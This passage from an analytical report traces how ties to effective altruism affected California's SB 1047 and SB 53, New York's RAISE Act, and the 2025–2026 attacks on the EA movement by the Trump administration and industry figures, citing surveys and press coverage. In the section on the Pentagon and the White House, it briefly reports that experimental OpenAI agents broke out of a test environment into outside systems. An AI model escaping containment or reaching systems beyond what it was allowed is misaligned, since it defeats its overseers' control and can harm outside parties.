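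Ball was friendlier toward the AI safety movement after the veto. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the next day, he called it a long-term friend of anyone who wanted technology to turn out well. He admitted that it had seen the future coming before he did, though he still found its model of technological change "often hopelessly naïve". He suggested breaking the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency rules, and working on those together. Winning probably made it easier to be generous, but the essay suggests he still believed in the movement's good faith.

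Ball now worried about the allies the AI safety movement might attract. Encode Justice had recruited more than a hundred members of SAG-AFTRA to support the bill, and he complained that some of them dismissed catastrophic risk and simply disliked AI. He feared that AI safety would become "just another generic left-wing cause". The broad coalition undercuts his August article, but it also gave him a new reason to be wary. If the campaign made technology optimists like Ball trust the movement less, its Hollywood allies may have been as much the reason as its funders.

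Some people on the left had the opposite complaint. Alex Hanna, head of research at the Distributed AI Research institute, told reporters that California's lawmakers had focused too much on existential risk and too little on discrimination. She would have preferred a ban on facial recognition in criminal investigations, and said that SB 1047 "got the most noise for God knows what reason". Her comments in KQED's story were about priorities and did not mention the sponsors. Not everyone on her side agreed. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity, which had lobbied for the discrimination bill, called the passage of SB 1047 important progress.

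### What the public knew

Hardly anyone outside politics and the technology industry knew enough about effective altruism to hold it against a bill. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed US adults between July and September 2024 and again between February and April 2025. The second survey had about 5,600 respondents, weighted to match the adult population on age, sex, income, race, education, region and party.

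In the second survey, 12 percent claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8 percent claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. When asked to explain EA, only about 1 to 2 percent showed that they knew what it was, and fewer than 1 percent did under a stricter standard. Neither figure had changed reliably since the first survey.

Among people who did know what EA was, 65 to 70 percent viewed it positively and 20 to 28 percent negatively, again with no reliable change. But one to two percent of 5,600 is only roughly 55 to 110 respondents, so approval could have fallen by ten points between the surveys without the researchers detecting it. The first survey also ran during the fight over SB 1047, so it isn't a reliable measure of opinion beforehand.

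Lower ratings of EA were more clearly linked to awareness of FTX. Under the stricter standard, people who had heard of the exchange rated EA at 4.4 on average, against 5.6 among people who had not. This is only a correlation in a small group, but it fits the idea that Bankman-Fried's fraud had hurt EA's reputation before most people could have heard of SB 1047.

The researchers also read a short description of EA to people who had not heard of it, and 57 percent responded positively, a slightly lower share than in the first survey. The drop was largest among Republicans, older people and those with less education. SB 1047's ties to EA can hardly explain the drop, since these respondents did not know what EA was.

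Rethink Priorities has links to the movement. It published the results on the Effective Altruism Forum and suggested which groups the EA community might try to reach. It also described EA favorably, as using "reasoning and evidence" to do good. These are reasons for caution about the approval figures. They matter less for the finding that almost nobody had heard of EA, since that result is unflattering to everyone involved.

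Support for SB 1047 in polls depended heavily on how pollsters described the bill. Senator Scott Wiener's office claimed "overwhelming, bipartisan support" in repeated polls, without saying who had paid for them or how the questions were worded. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions, and most Californians it polled were in favor. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described a new state agency and heavy fines for small startups, and found more people against it than for it. Neither group told respondents who had sponsored the bill, so their polls can't show whether knowing about the EA money would have changed anyone's mind.

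## Later safety laws and attacks on effective altruism, 2025 to December 2026

The year after the fight over SB 1047, Wiener introduced another AI safety bill in Sacramento and faced many of the same opponents. They could have reused what they had learned about CAIS, Open Philanthropy and Gray Swan, so if the first fight had made effective altruism a lasting liability, the damage should have shown there first.

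### SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he convened a group of experts with Fei-Fei Li as one of its three leaders. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision*, the group's final report of June 17, 2025 recommended a "trust, but verify" approach to AI developers without endorsing any particular bill. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that the recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had vetoed, though the report barely addressed legal liability.

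The panel's recommendations count against the idea that SB 1047 failed because its proposals came from a disreputable source. Newsom had picked the panel, and one of the bill's best-known critics helped to run it, but the panel still recommended much of what the bill had contained.

Wiener based SB 53 on the report. The new bill was a good deal weaker than the old one:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
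| Developers covered | Those training models above a computing and cost threshold | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained on more than 10^26 operations |
| Main duty | Test and safeguard the model, and withhold it if the risk is unreasonable | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | Yes | No new liability |
| Outside audits | Yes | None |

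SB 53 also required companies to report critical safety incidents, protected whistleblowers and revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster. An earlier draft would have required audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement shortly before the final votes. The removal doesn't seem to have been a response to critics' claim in 2024 that audits would create a market for Gray Swan. Hendrycks had given up his shares in the company more than a year earlier, and Transformer's account of the amendments doesn't mention him or the company.

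The CAIS Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53. Wiener's office listed Encode AI (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security Action California and a newer group, the Secure AI Project. The absence of Hendrycks's organization is probably the best evidence from SB 53 of lasting damage, since Wiener may have left it out because he thought it had become an embarrassment. But the evidence is weak, because the new sponsors also had EA connections. Nick Beckstead, a co-founder of the Secure AI Project, had run the FTX Foundation's Future Fund. Encode now employed Nathan Calvin, who had been the Action Fund's senior policy counsel during the SB 1047 campaign.

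Opponents of SB 53 don't seem to have used effective altruism against it. According to Transformer, they complained that the bill would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and add to a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to a comparable European code or a federal agreement. Most of the lobbying took place privately in Wiener's office, so somebody may have brought up effective altruism there, but the critics in 2024 had raised it publicly.

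Dean Ball had written the fullest attack on EA's influence over Wiener. By September 2025 he had left a job as an AI adviser in the White House, and he told Transformer he was about 75 percent confident the bill would become law that month. He doubted it would do much about ordinary Americans' worries, but added that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Li and her two co-leaders said in the announcement that the law moved toward the principles in their report (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

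Companies, investors and members of Congress had objected most to SB 1047's liability provisions in 2024, so Wiener would have had to soften them whoever had sponsored the bill. This weakens the argument that safety advocates had to settle for less because people trusted them less.

### New York and the 2026 campaigns

New York's RAISE Act, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores, passed the legislature in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. Two large states had now passed safety laws for the most advanced models within 15 months of Newsom's veto, which is evidence against the idea that the cause had lost its standing with state politicians.

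Bores then ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, named him as its first target in November 2025. It called the RAISE Act an example of the patchwork of state laws it wanted to prevent. Early in 2026, its affiliate ran advertisements to Democratic voters that attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities. At least in those advertisements, his opponents evidently expected immigration to move voters more than the funding of AI safety groups would.

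Wiener was running for Pelosi's House seat in San Francisco the same year. Neither contest is a good test of the EA label, because voters in a Democratic stronghold were choosing between candidates on housing, immigration, Israel and many other issues. Surveys by Rethink Priorities suggest that few of them knew what effective altruism was.

### The accusations of October 2025

Two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, senior people in Washington and at OpenAI questioned the motives of AI safety advocates within days of each other (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*).

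David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" in reply to an essay by its co-founder Jack Clark. He meant that the company was frightening people to get laws that would help it and burden smaller startups with paperwork. Anthropic had been the only major AI lab to endorse SB 53. The accusation resembles the one Pirate Wires had made against Hendrycks, that a safety advocate stood to profit from the rules he wanted. Sacks could have cited Gray Swan as a precedent, but Zeff's report of his remarks doesn't mention it. Anthropic was a far bigger target than Gray Swan, a startup in which Hendrycks no longer had a stake.

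Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the company's decision to subpoena Encode and six other nonprofits that had criticized it. Several had opposed OpenAI's restructuring, and Encode had filed a brief supporting Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Kwon said this raised questions "about who was funding them and whether there was any coordination".

That sounds like the 2024 argument about Open Philanthropy, but OpenAI suspected a different billionaire. It wanted the groups' communications about Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. It also asked Encode about its support for SB 53. Encode had also sponsored SB 1047, so OpenAI had an obvious opportunity to ask about that campaign if it considered it discreditable.

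The subpoenas made many of the nonprofit leaders Zeff contacted unwilling to speak except anonymously, for fear of retaliation. But their fear doesn't show that they lost credibility, and even OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, said publicly of the subpoenas that "this doesn't seem great".

Zeff himself brought up SB 1047 as an example of the industry behaving badly. In 2024, some venture capital firms had spread a rumor that the bill would send startup founders to jail. The Brookings Institution counted this among many "misrepresentations" of the bill.

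In late 2025, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* covered the Horizon Institute, whose fellows Politico had already written about in 2023. It reported $2.9 million in seed money from Open Philanthropy and $11.8 million from Good Ventures in 2023, and quoted an ethics campaigner who called the placements a conflict of interest. The policy at stake was controls on chip exports to China. Horizon replied that it took no policy positions and that its fellows answered to their host offices. Nine of the fellows in Congress had worked for Republicans and six for Democrats.

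### The Pentagon and the White House in 2026

The attacks became much louder in 2026 and came from more powerful people. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over what limits the company could put on military use of its models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to strong-arm the military. He was complaining about a contractor's refusal, and could have made the same complaint if California had never considered an AI bill.

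The main campaign began in mid-September. On July 21, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face had disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and into outside systems. A week later, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. By September, Altman, Amodei, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had called for a slower pace.

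Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. Sacks, by then a former White House official who still advised Trump, said that groups linked to effective altruism belonged to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. Mathur (2026) recounted in *P(doom)* that on September 16 an account linked to the department also posted that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country".

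*This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) is the most useful article for tracing the cause, because it set out to explain why the administration had turned on EA. Scribner wrote that the calls for a slowdown triggered the turn. As background, he cited Bankman-Fried's fraud, Open Philanthropy's $30 million donation to OpenAI in 2017, and the EA ties of Anthropic's early staff and funders. He did not mention SB 1047 or Gray Swan.

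Other attacks drew on much the same material:

- The technology executive Shyam Sankar called EA the "unseen force driving AI safety discourse" and compared its adherents to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, also mocked the movement's concern for shrimp.
- A memo by a Trump political adviser circulated in the White House. As Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, reported, it said EA "built the AI-doom pipeline", described Amodei's family and professional connections to the movement as "The Anthropic knot", and made sure to mention Bankman-Fried.
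- Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, followed the money behind *Pacing the Frontier*. The article connected its two supporting nonprofits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, with EA donors and institutions, including a charity that had received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund.

Wang's article in the Stanford Review, a conservative student publication, most resembles the funding stories of 2024 of any of these. It involves Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, but Wang introduced Encode as a backer of the July letter and began the story with the Hugging Face incident.

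Critics on the left have also brought up FTX again. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complained that the movement's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists. It noted that Manifund, an EA fundraising body, had hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted over the FTX fraud.

SB 1047 could have helped build the opposition without anyone mentioning it. Critics writing for a national audience in 2026 had little reason to cite a state bill that had died two years earlier, even if it had shaped their views. The bill also gave Andreessen Horowitz and others practice in campaigning against AI safety groups, which may have influenced these critics indirectly. Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the firm, later became a White House adviser and told safety advocates in October 2025 that they were out of touch.

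But the timing fits poorly with the idea that SB 1047 caused the hostility. If it had, attacks on EA should have been prominent in 2025, when Wiener and his allies returned with SB 53. They peaked a year later, within days of the industry's leaders asking for a slowdown. EA was also a convenient target for reasons unrelated to the bill. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cited a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of the movement's members leaned left, and noted that some had argued for open borders.

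Dislike of the movement extended beyond Trump's allies. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that EA's beliefs were "crazy" and dangerous, and that what it said about AI safety was "bullshit". EA had lost credibility with this donor, or never had it, but the donor was anonymous and had money in the industry.

Some legislators had become easier to persuade. In 2024 Representative Ted Lieu had wanted safety advocates to tell him what specific harm a law would prevent. Two days after the Hugging Face disclosure, he and a Republican colleague introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and he said the danger of advanced models was "no longer theoretical". Wang was suspicious of this too, because Anthropic was among Lieu's largest sources of campaign money. The break-in seems a likelier reason for the change, since it was the kind of specific harm Lieu had wanted advocates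 to name.

### What the polls measured

The campaign against EA did not make Americans noticeably calmer about AI. Forlini cited a recent Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity.

Forlini wrote that anti-AI sentiment seemed to have grown since the administration started its campaign. The campaign may not have caused that growth, because during the same weeks the public was also reading about rogue agents and hearing the heads of AI companies ask for a slowdown. Either could easily have had more effect than the campaign's posts on X.

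The philosopher Peter Singer, whose work helped to inspire EA, went further. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, Singer (2026) cited a Quinnipiac poll in which more than two thirds of Americans were concerned about the speed of AI development, and concluded that effective altruists were in step with the public. They were on that issue, but somebody can fear AI and also think that effective altruists are a cult, and neither the Politico nor the Quinnipiac figure measures how many people do. Rethink Priorities' figures on attitudes to EA itself predate the Pentagon's posts by more than a year, so they can't be used to measure how the posts affected its reputation.

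The attacks have brought effective altruism attention. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported that the New York Post had called EA a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller had called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said people were now curious about the movement and that "We're on an up right now", citing attendance at a conference in New York in October. But his job gives him a reason to be upbeat, and people who travel to an EA conference don't represent the public. The article gave the FTX collapse as the cause of earlier damage to the movement.

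### Distance from the label

Many people in AI safety now avoid calling themselves effective altruists. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired in 2025 that "I don't identify with that terminology", although she is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading figure in effective altruism who works at the company. Dario Amodei also denies being a member of the movement. Such denials have not persuaded critics, who give more weight to the personal connections.

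Some effective altruists have described the trend themselves. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post on the movement's own forum, said that people who once identified with EA now call themselves "people working on AI safety". According to the post, they do this partly for political reasons, because a niche ideology gets in the way of large alliances, and partly because they sincerely think AI matters more than anything else EA does. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* said that much of the movement had adopted a "PR mentality" after FTX. If so, the worry about reputation began before SB 1047 existed.

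Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It said the new name reflected its wish to work with more donors besides Moskovitz and Tuna. It may also have welcomed a new name after appearing in so many hostile articles, but the change did not stop Scribner from introducing it as "an EA-linked organization now known as Coefficient Giving".

Hendrycks has moved furthest. On September 9, 2026, a few days before the Pentagon's first post, he published the essay *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) in AI Frontiers, a magazine that CAIS launched in 2025. He warned that utilitarians at AI companies, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to get it.

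In November the magazine published *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026), which argued that the movement was too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead.

A cynic would say that CAIS was protecting itself. The EA label had hurt Hendrycks in 2024 and had since become far more damaging, and criticizing the movement was a good way to shed it.

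This is probably partly true, but Hendrycks had already denied being an effective altruist in 2023. CAIS had received its last Open Philanthropy grant that October, so it could criticize EA without risking that income. Trump's officials attack EA for trying to slow AI down, while the AI Frontiers article criticizes EA as too entangled with the industry to stop it. An organization that only wanted to placate the administration would hardly have demanded more restraint.
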